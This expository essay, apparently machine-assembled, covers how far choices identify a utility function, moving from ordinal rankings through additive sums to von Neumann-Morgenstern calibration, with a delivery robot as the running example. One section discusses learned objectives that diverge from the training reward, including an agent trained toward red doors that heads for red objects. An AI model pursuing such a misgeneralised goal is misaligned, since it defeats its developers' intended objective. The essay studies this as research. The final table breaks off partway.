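# Ordinal versus cardinal identification of utility from choices under risk

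## Utility functions, lotteries and what behaviour can show

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome that a choice can lead to, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Researchers use utility functions to describe and predict the choices of people, firms, animals and machines. They can't observe these functions directly, so they infer them from choices, and how much they can infer depends on what the agent was choosing between. Choices between outcomes that are certain determine only a ranking, which economists call ordinal information. If the agent maximises expected utility, choices between gambles provide cardinal information, which determines the numbers themselves except for the zero point and the unit. Those two are set by convention, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

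### A delivery robot

A delivery robot's trips can end in one of three ways: the parcel reaches the customer (A), the robot leaves it at a depot for the customer to collect (B), or the parcel goes missing (C). The robot prefers A to B and B to C. Since the zero point and the unit are free choices, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Only u(B) is then unknown, and it lies somewhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.95 would make the depot nearly as good as a delivery, while 0.05 would make it hardly better than a loss.

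Three outcomes suffice only if nothing else about a trip matters. An outcome has to include every detail that the utility function may depend on, so if a wet parcel can have lower utility than a dry one, A must be split into two outcomes. The level of detail matters because, with fine enough descriptions, any behaviour fits some utility function.

A menu is the set of options open to an agent on one occasion. The agent makes an argmax choice when it picks an option with the highest utility on the menu. If several options tie for the highest utility, it may pick any of them. "The agent prefers A to B" then means that it picks A from a menu containing only A and B.

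According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, and this judgement explains the choice. Revealed preference theory, popular among economists, equates preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. An agent that has no opinion about two options but must pick one may have no preference on the first view, but it always has one on the second. Behavioural data show preferences in the revealed sense, but whether anything behind the choices corresponds to them is a separate question.

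Now put a main road between the robot and the customer. If the robot crosses, it delivers the parcel with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p. Crossing is a lottery, that is, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so crossing is worth

p · u(A) + (1 − p) · u(C) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p.

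The depot is worth u(B) for certain, so a robot that maximises expected utility crosses when p is above u(B) and goes to the depot when p is below it. The unknown u(B) is thus the chance of delivery at which the robot is indifferent between the road and the depot. The robot need not compute any averages for this to hold. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern stated conditions under which an agent's preferences over lotteries look as if it computed average utilities.

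### Choices in sequence

Real robots make many small choices in a row, and machine-learning researchers have a standard way to describe this, the Markov decision process. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set it out, it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, possibly at random. The reward is a number attached to each step. The return adds the rewards up over a whole path through the states, with later ones shrunk by the discount:

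r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

For short episodes people often skip the discount and simply add. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

We can treat each complete path as an outcome and its return as that outcome's utility. Suppose the robot's operator gives no reward until a trip ends, and then gives 1 for a delivery, 0.3 for ending at the depot and 0 for a loss. Without discounting, a trip's return equals its final reward.

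When transitions are deterministic, an action always has the same result, so a policy that does not itself randomise leads from a given start to exactly one path. Picking the best policy is then the same as picking the best certain outcome. With random transitions, each policy yields a lottery over paths, so an agent picking the best policy is choosing among lotteries even if no one has offered it a gamble.

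### What it means to identify a utility function

The terms for describing what we can learn from data come mostly from econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls a parameter identified if, given a model, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In a textbook example of failed identification, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More observations of the same kind would not have separated demand from supply.

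Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, meaning assumptions about how the data arise. For utility functions, the crucial assumption links preferences to behaviour. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's objective from its actions, call this link a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field's three dominant models. In the first, the agent behaves optimally. In the second, "Boltzmann rationality", it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, according to an exponential formula. In the third, it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The same actions can support different conclusions under different models.

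Given a behavioural model, a utility function predicts data. Two utility functions are indistinguishable if they predict the same data. The feasible set contains every utility function that fits the observed data. For example, the robot might meet only two roads, one with a 25% chance of a successful delivery and one with an 85% chance. It goes to the depot instead of crossing the first, but it crosses the second. If it maximises expected utility, its utility for the depot, u(B), lies between 0.25 and 0.85. More trips past the same two roads would not narrow that interval.

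The feasible set can often be described by the transformations that leave the predictions unchanged. Skalse and colleagues say that data determine a reward function "up to" a set of transformations when two reward functions produce the same data if and only if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. For ordinal identification, the set contains every transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes, while for cardinal identification it contains only the positive affine transformations, which replace u with a·u + b, where a is greater than zero. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller ranks three holiday destinations, and the middle one is three quarters of the way up the scale from worst to best. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 describe this traveller's preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5, which are obtained by multiplying the first three by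 4 and adding 1.

Data can determine some features of a utility function without determining the whole function. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the parameters identifiable if it takes the same value for all candidates that the data cannot tell apart. The utility of the middle destination is not identifiable, because it is 3/4 on one scale and 4 on the other. Its position as a share of the distance from worst to best is identifiable, since (3/4 − 0)/(1 − 0) and (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) both equal 3/4. For the robot, setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 makes this share equal to u(B). This convention loses no information, but it adds none about the depot. If only the ranking is known, u(B) could be any value strictly between 0 and 1.

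### When the leftover ambiguity matters

An observer may not need to identify a utility function exactly. According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the candidates that fit the data give the same result in that use. Suppose two candidates for the robot are u(B) = 0.3 and u(B) = 0.8. Both predict that it will choose the depot on the 25% road and cross on the 85% road. If the robot will only ever see those roads, it doesn't matter which candidate is correct. But on a road with a 50% chance, the robot will cross if u(B) = 0.3 and not if u(B) = 0.8.

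Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the purpose of the inference as well as the environment. Skalse and Abate distinguish an engineer who infers a reward function to imitate a demonstrator from an observer who wants to understand what the demonstrator wants. A wrong reward function that yields the right actions is good enough for the engineer but not for the observer. Their general finding for the three standard behavioural models agrees with the robot example. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learned reward function is used in the environment where it was learned, but the function is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one.

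Beliefs raise the same difficulty, because an observer can easily mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in goals. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an average score. They give two causal models that the AI might have internalised. Both reproduce everything seen in training, where treatment 1 averages 0.6 and treatment 0 averages 0.4. The AI then moves to patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Under the first model, treatment 1 now averages 0.8 and treatment 0 averages 0.2, so the AI should still choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 1 averages 0.4 and treatment 0 averages 0.8, so it should switch. The AI's goal is the same in both cases, so an observer who attributed the switch to a different utility function would be wrong.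 The classical results about lotteries avoid this problem by assuming that agent and observer agree on the probabilities, which is reasonable for a printed lottery ticket but less obviously so for a robot waiting to cross a road.

Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour can be informative. In some new environments, the training data rule out certain decisions under every internal model that fits them, and occasionally all but one. In the medical example, the data rule out neither treatment.

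### Reward, attributed utility and inner workings

The "goal" of a trained AI system can mean the reward its developers used in training, the utility function an observer attributes to its behaviour, or whatever inside the system produces that behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives these separate names. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems; in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. The behavioural objective is the one the system appears to optimise, or more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. The mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") is an objective that the system itself represents and uses to search among its possible outputs.

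A system need not have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. One can still attribute to it the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which it achieves perfectly, but this utility function is trivial and uninformative. On their definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs.

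The robot's reward, the utility attributed to it from its choices, and its internal workings can all differ. Its operator rewards the depot with 0.3 and trains the robot on the 25% and 85% roads. It learns to use the depot on the first and cross on the second. Training doesn't change it further because these are already the best choices. Later tests on other roads show that it crosses only when the chance of delivery is above 80%. An observer who assumes expected utility therefore attributes u(B) = 0.8 to it, although the depot's reward was 0.3. The robot might contain a planner that stores 0.8, or it might have learned to cross whenever its camera shows fewer than four cars, in which case it stores no value for the depot. As long as four cars correspond to an 80% chance of delivery, tests on the road cannot distinguish these mechanisms. They may lead to different choices after dark, when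 headlights disrupt the count.

Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example involving a training reward. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the agent may competently head for a red object instead of a door.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) denies that reward should count as a kind of utility function. Utility expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another. Reward, on Turner's account, strengthens whichever computations led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting away trash will probably come to pursue putting away trash rather than reward. The argument concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. One reply posted beneath the essay agrees that learned policies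 are probably not purely optimising anything, but doubts the specific departures from reward that Turner describes. What trained agents tend to end up pursuing is an empirical question. Whatever the answer, the number a developer writes into a training script is a different object from the goal the resulting system pursues, and showing that they coincide takes evidence.

### The question

How much of an agent's utility function can be determined from its choices, and under which assumptions? For the robot, the question is what someone would have to observe and assume to learn u(B), rather than only that it lies between 0 and 1. For a trained AI system, the question is whether randomness in the training environment, which turns ordinary actions into choices between lotteries, narrows down the learned goal beyond a ranking of outcomes. A further question is whether the answer describes the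 system's inner workings or only the utility function that an observer may attribute to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how strong the assumptions must be for behaviour to identify a goal. Behavioural experiments can in principle do so if the observer has full information, the agent maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments freely.

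## What choices between certain outcomes determine

The delivery robot's choices between certain outcomes determine only that u(B) is between 0 and 1. For any finite set of outcomes, such choices determine no more than a ranking, provided that the utility function may assign any numbers to the outcomes.

### Same ranking, same choices

Let u be a utility function on a finite set of outcomes, and let f be a strictly increasing function, so that f(s) > f(t) whenever s > t. Let v(x) = f(u(x)) for every outcome x. Then u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y). The same outcomes therefore maximize u and v on every menu, ties included, so the two functions allow the same choices.

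Conversely, if u and v allow the same choices from every menu, then v is a strictly increasing transformation of u. From the menu {x, y}, the agent may pick x under u exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), and under v exactly when v(x) ≥ v(y), so each inequality holds exactly when the other does. Let f be defined on the values that u takes by f(u(x)) = v(x). If u(x) = u(y), then v(x) = v(y), so the definition is consistent. If u(x) > u(y), then v(x) > v(y), so f is strictly increasing. Straight lines between the finitely many points (u(x), v(x)) extend f to the numbers in between and keep it strictly increasing.

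The proof uses only menus of two, so an observer who has seen the choice from every pair learns nothing more from larger menus. Squaring the robot's utilities is an order-preserving transformation. It leaves u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1 unchanged and lowers u(B) from 0.9 to 0.81. Squaring six times in total lowers u(B) to about 0.001, and the robot still makes the same choices.

A ranking settles some comparisons between utility differences. Since B lies between A and C, the gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B, whatever the numbers. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, works out which comparisons a ranking settles. Four outcomes a, b, c and d have 24 strict orderings, and in 16 of them the ordering alone determines whether u(a) − u(b) exceeds u(c) − u(d). In 12 of those 16, one difference is positive and the other negative, and in the remaining four, one gap contains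 the other. The ranking leaves the comparison open when the gaps lie side by side or partly overlap. The robot's gaps from A to B and from B to C lie side by side, so its ranking doesn't determine whether u(B) is above or below one half.

### Seeing less than the ranking

An observer often learns only part of an agent's ranking. Suppose an agent picks w from a menu of w, x, y and z. If there are no ties, w ranks first, but the other three could be in any of six orders. Offering the same menu again doesn't rule out any of them. If ties are possible, there are 75 rankings of four options, and 26 of them have w at the top, alone or tied. In one of those 26, the agent is indifferent between all four.

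An observer who controls the menu can learn the agent's full ordering if there are no ties. After the agent picks w from all four outcomes, the observer removes w, and the agent's second choice leaves two possible orderings. If the observer then removes that outcome too, the third choice leaves only one. For n outcomes, n − 1 choices made this way always suffice. Extra choices can also refute the model. If the agent picks w from all four outcomes but x from {w, x}, no utility function without ties fits.

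In a fixed deterministic environment, an agent faces the same set of paths every time it starts from a given point. Its best path is always available, so observing its choices from that point does not reveal how it ranks the other paths against each other.

### Ordinalism in economics

Economists reached the ranking result while working on consumer demand. Marshall, Walras and Edgeworth had treated utility as a quantity measurable given enough facts. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto replaced this quantity with a scale of preferences. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, thought that probably none of Pareto's contributions was more important, and they restated his argument in words. One can derive a scale of preferences from a utility function but not the reverse, because any index that rises with preference serves equally well. Successive positions could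 be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and no behaviour would distinguish the two series.

Hicks and Allen then asked which concepts of demand theory remain meaningful when utility is only ordinal. Marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of one good, does not, but the marginal rate of substitution does. This rate is the amount of one good that would just compensate a consumer for losing a marginal unit of another. It equals the ratio of the two goods' marginal utilities, and a smooth increasing transformation f of utility multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Ordinal data can therefore determine exact rates of exchange between goods, but not amounts of utility.

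Hicks and Allen found that the traditional definition of complementary goods is ambiguous when utility is only ordinal. Under that definition, which Pareto and Edgeworth used, two goods are complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. For positive quantities x and y, the functions xy, log x + log y and −1/(xy) rank all bundles the same way. The marginal utility of x is y under the first, 1/x under the second and 1/(x²y) under the third, so more y raises it, leaves it unchanged or lowers it, depending on the function.

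Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide ordinalism into three claims: utility functions merely represent preferences, preferences merely order the options, and an observer can learn only that order from choices. In the 1930s some economists gave up the second claim. Pareto had already considered whether a consumer could compare one move between baskets of goods with another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange revived the idea in 1934, and in 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt derived a cardinal utility function from an ordering of such moves. Moscati, in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces cardinal utility to this discussion of moves between baskets, whereas popular histories place it before Pareto.

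Allen objected in 1935 that acts of choice can't express comparisons between differences in preference, which would have to rest on introspection. Twenty years later Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet described a choice that seems to express such a comparison. A person who owns a toaster and a floor waxer chooses between trading the toaster for a waffle iron and trading the waxer for a blender. Baccelli and Mongin defend this as genuine choice evidence about differences in preference, and it involves no lottery.

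I think a weaker form of Allen's objection still holds, because the person is choosing between two pairs, a waffle iron with a waxer and a toaster with a blender.

 If the utility of a pair is the sum of the utilities of its items, she takes the waffle iron when

u(waffle iron) + u(waxer) > u(toaster) + u(blender),

which rearranges to

u(waffle iron) − u(toaster) > u(blender) − u(waxer).

Unless the utility of a pair is assumed to be the sum of the utilities of its items, a choice between two pairs shows only which pair the person prefers. That assumption fails for someone who wants a waffle iron mainly when she also has a blender to mix the batter.

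### When utility is a sum

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, online edition 2013), Debreu studied cardinal utility in three settings: choices between lotteries, random choices, and choices between options made up of independent factors. The third setting needs no probabilities, and measurement theorists call this approach additive conjoint measurement.

Let an outcome be a list (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the quantities of n goods. Its utility is additive if it has the form u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ). MIT's *Separable Preferences*, a set of lecture notes, states the theorem of Debreu in a version that also draws on Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. It has four conditions:

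- The agent can compare any two outcomes, and its preferences are transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z) and continuous.
- Each factor varies over a connected range, without gaps.
- At least three factors matter to the agent.
- If two options share the same levels of some factors, changing those shared levels never reverses the preference between them.

An additive utility function then exists. Any other additive function for the same preferences has components α·uᵢ + βᵢ, where α is positive and the same for every factor. Choices between certain outcomes therefore determine the ratios of utility differences, both within a factor and across factors.

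An observer can find these ratios by looking for indifference. For example, a consumer ranks bundles of bread, cheese and wine by the product of the three quantities, and starts with one unit of each. She is indifferent between gaining a second loaf and gaining a second cheese. She is also as well off with two loaves, two cheeses and one wine as with four loaves, one cheese and one wine. If utility is a sum of separate utilities for each good, going from two loaves to four therefore adds as much utility as the second cheese, which adds as much as the second loaf. Repeating this comparison gives equal steps in utility between 1, 2, 4 and 8 loaves, so the scale is logarithmic.

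But the product also represents her preferences, and on that scale the step from two loaves to four is twice the step from one to two. Her choices are equally consistent with both scales, and only the requirement that utility be a sum singles out the logarithm. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function "relatively cardinal" if it is unique up to a positive affine transformation within a given format, in this case a sum.

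The requirement of three factors also matters. MIT's notes give a counterexample with two, in which x₁ is 1, 2 or 3, x₂ is 1, 3 or 5, and utility is x₁x₂ plus x₁ raised to the power x₂:

| | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 3 | x₂ = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁ = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x₁ = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More of either factor is always better, so the ranking within one factor never depends on the other. But no sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ represents the ranking of the pairs. In such a sum, the tie at 4 would mean that raising x₂ from 1 to 3 adds as much as raising x₁ from 1 to 2, and the tie at 6 would mean that raising x₂ from 1 to 5 adds as much as raising x₁ from 1 to 3. These two equalities would imply that (2, 5) ties with (3, 3), but their values in the table are 42 and 36.

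A result about sequences over time matches reinforcement learning more closely. MIT's notes attribute it to Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970). The factors are now time periods, at least three of them, each with the same connected range of possibilities. One further condition, stationarity, requires that the order of two streams stay the same when both are moved one period later and the same item fills the gap. The agent then ranks streams by a discounted sum with one utility function for all periods. Its choices between certain streams determine the discount factor uniquely and the utility function up to a positive affine transformation.

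### Adding rewards over steps

The robot's trips show the same effect without a continuum. If each trip is one step of a longer task, the step rewards for a delivery, a depot drop and a loss could be (3, 2, 0) or (5, 2, 0). Both sets of rewards rank single trips in the same order, but they lead to different choices between two certain schedules, one with a delivery and a loss and the other with two depot drops. Without discounting, the rewards (3, 2, 0) total 3 for the first schedule and 4 for the second, so the robot chooses the two depot drops. The rewards (5, 2, 0) total 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so it chooses the delivery and the loss.

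On the scale where a loss is 0 and a delivery is 1, u(B) is 2/3 under the first set of rewards and 2/5 under the second. The choice between the two schedules shows whether u(B) is above one half. Longer schedules can test other values, because the robot prefers n depot drops to k deliveries and n − k losses when u(B) is above k/n. With ten trips, an observer can place u(B) within an interval of width 0.1. The share of deliveries, k/n, takes the place of the probability p on the main road.

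Discounting changes which comparisons are informative. If the delivery comes first, the rewards (3, 2, 0) give the delivery and the loss a total of 3, against 2 + 2γ for the alternative. When γ is below one half, the delivery and the loss win, as they do under (5, 2, 0), so this comparison no longer distinguishes the two sets of rewards.

Skalse and colleagues treat the general case in their Theorem 3.10, which assumes an observer who sees without error which of any two trajectory fragments has the higher return. A fragment is any finite run of consecutive steps that the environment allows, including a single step or an empty run, which has a return of zero. In every environment, multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the comparisons unchanged, as does any change to the rewards of impossible transitions. Among possible transitions, a change can leave the comparisons intact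 only if it preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. This is because comparing single steps reveals the order of their rewards, and comparing a step with the empty run reveals whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless when all schedules have the same length, but here it would make longer fragments look better or worse.

Where the answer falls between these bounds depends on the environment. Skalse and colleagues reach the tight bound with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ, so taking the better action once ties with taking the worse one twice. Any other reward function that fits the comparisons must reproduce this tie, so it must keep the ratio of the rewards and can differ only by rescaling. Their example for the loose bound has a single non-zero reward, so every change that keeps its sign is also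 a rescaling. In a slightly larger environment, three actions earn 3, 2 and 1, and each leads to a state where every later reward is zero. No fragment contains more than one non-zero reward, so the rewards 100, 2 and 1 produce exactly the same comparisons, although they are not a rescaling of the original rewards.

The environment with one state and two actions can also be far from the tight bound. Suppose γ = 0.1 and the rewards are 1 and ρ. Where two fragments first differ in their actions, the better action gains ρ − 1, and later steps can reduce this advantage by at most ρ/9. If ρ is above 9/8, the fragment with the better action at that step therefore always wins. If one fragment merely continues the other, the longer one wins because all rewards are positive. So ρ = 2 and ρ = 100 give the same order for all fragments, and even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them. At ρ = 1.1,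 however, a tie between two fragments fixes ρ exactly.

### When deterministic means ordinal

If a utility function may assign any numbers to outcomes, choices between certain outcomes reveal at most a ranking of them. The same holds for complete paths when each path counts as one outcome and its utility need not be the sum of the utilities of its steps.

Choices between certain outcomes give purely ordinal information about step rewards only if the ranking of single steps already settles every comparison the agent faces. To test this exactly for undiscounted paths of equal length, we can sort each path's steps from best to worst and compare the paths place by place. If one path is at least as good in every place, the ranking settles the comparison and the choice adds nothing. If each path is better in some place, the choice carries more than ordinal information. For example, if path P's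 i-th step is better than path Q's, we can assign a reward close to 1 to every step at least as good as P's i-th step, and close to 0 to every worse step. P then has at least i highly rewarded steps and Q has fewer, so P has the higher total. The same construction at a place where Q is better gives Q the higher total. Both sets of rewards respect the ranking, so the agent's choice rules out at least one of them. The ranking therefore doesn't settle the choice between a delivery plus a loss and two depot drops, but it does settle the choice between a delivery plus a depot drop and two depot drops.

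Return is defined as a sum of rewards, so an observer studying the training reward can assume the sum. For a goal that a trained system has learned, the sum is a hypothesis. The system's choices can be evidence against it, for example if its preference between two ways of starting a task changes when the ending they share changes.

Even if a sum of rewards fits an agent's choices between certain paths, it doesn't determine how the agent handles risk. An agent that maximises expected return and one that maximises the expected square root of the return make the same choices between certain paths with non-negative returns. Given a choice between a sure return of 1.5 and an even chance of 4 or 0, the first agent takes the gamble because its expected return is 2. The second agent takes the sure return because its square root is about 1.22, while the expected square root for the gamble is 1.

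## What preferences over lotteries determine

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries determine its utility function, except for the zero point and the unit, if the preferences meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the older idea of measuring desires with gambles to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

### The four axioms

Let L ≽ M mean that the agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M. L ≻ M means that it finds L better, and L ∼ M means that it finds them equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)M is a lottery that gives L with probability p and M with probability 1 − p. A certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives it with probability 1.

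- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M.
- Independence: for any N and any p greater than 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

These conditions apply to every lottery over the outcomes, including many that nobody will ever offer. They also require the assumption that when a lottery's prizes are themselves lotteries, the agent cares only about the overall probability of each final outcome. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* mentions this assumption and several other sets of axioms for expected utility.

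For the delivery robot, continuity means that some chance of delivery makes the road exactly as good as the depot. The axiom rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the many people who say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

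Independence requires that whatever two lotteries have in common not affect which one the agent prefers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the warehouse loses the parcel before the robot sets off. The robot's plan makes no difference in that case, so the risk should not affect whether it plans to cross the road or go to the depot. People often violate this axiom in experiments.

The words "exactly when" let the axiom exclude some preferences that don't maximise expected utility. For example, a robot might find all roads with any chance of delivery equally good, and prefer each of them to a certain loss. It satisfies a weaker axiom, on which mixing in a third lottery never reverses a preference, but it doesn't maximise expected utility, which would rise with the chance of delivery. The robot violates the full axiom because it prefers a road with a 50% chance of delivery to a certain loss,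 but if each is mixed half and half with a certain delivery, it finds the two mixtures equally good, since both have some chance of delivery.

The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u on the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ has the following property. For any lotteries L and M, with probabilities L₁, …, Lₙ and M₁, …, Mₙ,

L ≽ M exactly when L₁·u(x₁) + … + Lₙ·u(xₙ) ≥ M₁·u(x₁) + … + Mₙ·u(xₙ).

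Any other function with this property is a positive affine transformation of u.

We can easily check that an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms. Independence holds because mixing L and M with N multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount to each, so the sign of their difference stays the same. The other half of the theorem requires constructing u from the preferences.

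### Calibrating the depot

We keep u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, offer the robot a choice between the depot and a road, and vary the road's chance of delivery until the robot is indifferent. Such a chance p exists by continuity, and we set u(B) = p.

Independence guarantees that only one value of p works, because a higher chance of delivery is always better. A certain delivery differs from a road with a delivery chance q below 1 only in the remaining 1 − q of cases, where it gives A instead of C. Since A ≻ C, the certain delivery is better by independence. A road with a higher chance than q is a mixture of a certain delivery and the q road, so, by independence again, it is better than the q road.

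The same method gives a value for any lottery. Suppose that u(B) = 0.6 and that a trip has a 20% chance of delivery, a 50% chance of ending at the depot and a 30% chance of loss. The robot is indifferent between the depot and a 60% road, so by independence we can replace the depot with that road without making the trip better or worse. The overall chance of delivery is now

0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.5,

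which is also the trip's expected utility. Every lottery reduces in this way to a road whose chance of delivery equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the robot prefers roads with higher chances, it prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. With more outcomes, we calibrate each one against the best and the worst.

### Why the numbers are unique

We chose u(A) and u(C) freely, and the robot's preferences then determined u(B). Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof that nothing else is free. Let A and C be the best and worst of any finite set of outcomes, with A ≻ C, and suppose that the expectations of u and v both represent the agent's preferences over lotteries. For any outcome x, let

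λ = (u(x) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

Then u(x) = λ·u(A) + (1 − λ)·u(C), so the agent is indifferent between x and the lottery λA + (1 − λ)C. Since v represents the same preferences, v(x) = λ·v(A) + (1 − λ)·v(C). Substituting for λ gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where

a = (v(A) − v(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)) and b = v(C) − a·u(C).

Both differences in a are positive, so a is positive. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, u and v are both constant, so they differ only by a constant.

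The preferences therefore determine the ratios of utility differences. Subtracting one utility from another removes b, and dividing one difference by another removes a. If u(B) = 0.6, the utility difference between a loss and the depot is 1.5 times the difference between the depot and a delivery.

Squaring the robot's utilities preserves its choices between certain outcomes, but it is not an affine transformation, so it must change some preference between lotteries. Suppose squaring lowers u(B), the utility of the depot, from 0.6 to 0.36. An even gamble between a delivery and a loss has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases, so a robot with u(B) = 0.6 prefers the depot, while a robot with u(B) = 0.36 prefers the gamble. The two robots disagree about a road exactly when its chance of delivery is between 0.36 and 0.6.

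Denti adds a result about agents that almost share their preferences. One agent follows another if, whenever the leader finds one option at least as good as a second, the follower does too. When outcomes are certain, a follower can be less discriminating than its leader. For example, it might be indifferent between a delivery and the depot when the leader prefers the delivery. Among lotteries, if both agents satisfy the axioms, the follower either has exactly the leader's preferences or is indifferent between everything. This is because the follower must share all the leader's indifferences, such as one between the depot and a road with a 60% chance of delivery.

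### A constant rate of exchange

Independence makes preferences linear in probability, and the ratios of utility differences come from this linearity. If L ∼ M, mixing both with L shows that every mixture of L and M is as good as L. With three outcomes, we can plot each lottery as a point, with its chance of loss on one axis and its chance of delivery on the other. Each set of lotteries that the agent finds equally good then lies on a straight line. Mixing with a third lottery moves these lines without changing their slope, so they are all parallel.

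Their common slope is a rate of exchange between probabilities. Suppose that u(B) = 0.6 and that we raise the chance of loss by one percentage point at the expense of the depot. To compensate the robot, we must also move 1.5 percentage points from the depot to a delivery. The delivery adds 0.015 to expected utility, and the 2.5 points taken from the depot remove 0.025 · 0.6 = 0.015. In general, the rate is

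(u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(B)).

For the robot with u(B) = 0.36, it is only about 0.56.

A ranking of lotteries determines this rate, just as a ranking of bundles determines Hicks and Allen's rate of exchange between goods. The rate for goods usually changes as the consumer gets more of one and less of the other. But under independence, the rate for probabilities is the same for all lotteries, so one number describes the robot's attitude to the depot. Without independence, the rate might be 1.5 for some lotteries and 0.5 for others, and the value we found for u(B) would depend on which lotteries we used.

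### Learning from finitely many choices

Calibration relies on finding an exact indifference, but an observer usually sees only choices. If the agent picks L over M and maximises expected utility, then

(L₁ − M₁)·u(x₁) + … + (Lₙ − Mₙ)·u(xₙ) ≥ 0.

Under expected utility, a preference between two lotteries gives a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, because the observer knows the probabilities. A choice between certain outcomes gives an inequality of the form u(x) − u(y) ≥ 0, which can only put the utilities in order. Lotteries provide inequalities with other coefficients, which can restrict the utilities beyond their order.

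These inequalities make the feasible set a convex cone, which means that multiplying a function in the set by a positive number, or adding two functions in the set, gives another function in the set. Constant functions belong to it because the differences in probability add up to zero. If the agent strictly prefers the best outcome to the worst, we can set the utilities of these outcomes to 1 and 0, which leaves n − 2 unknown utilities between 0 and 1.

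For example, suppose the robot's trips have a fourth possible outcome, a late delivery D, which the robot ranks between A and B. The unknowns are now u(D) and u(B), and the ranking implies that u(D) is at least u(B). If the robot picks the depot over an even gamble between D and C, then u(B) is at least half of u(D). If it also picks an even gamble between D and B over a 70% road, then u(D) + u(B) is at least 1.4. The feasible pairs (u(D), u(B)) form a four-sided region with corners at (0.7, 0.7), (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and about (0.93, 0.47). Together with the ranking, the two choices therefore imply that u(D) is at least 0.7 and u(B) at least about 0.47, and they rule out many combinations within those limits.

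When only u(B) is unknown, the best strategy is to offer a road whose chance of delivery is in the middle of the current interval. Each answer then halves the interval. For a robot with u(B) = 0.6 that never makes mistakes, seven questions go as follows:

| Chance of delivery | Choice | Interval left for u(B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | depot | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | road | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | road | 0.5 to 0.625 |
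| 0.5625 | depot | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
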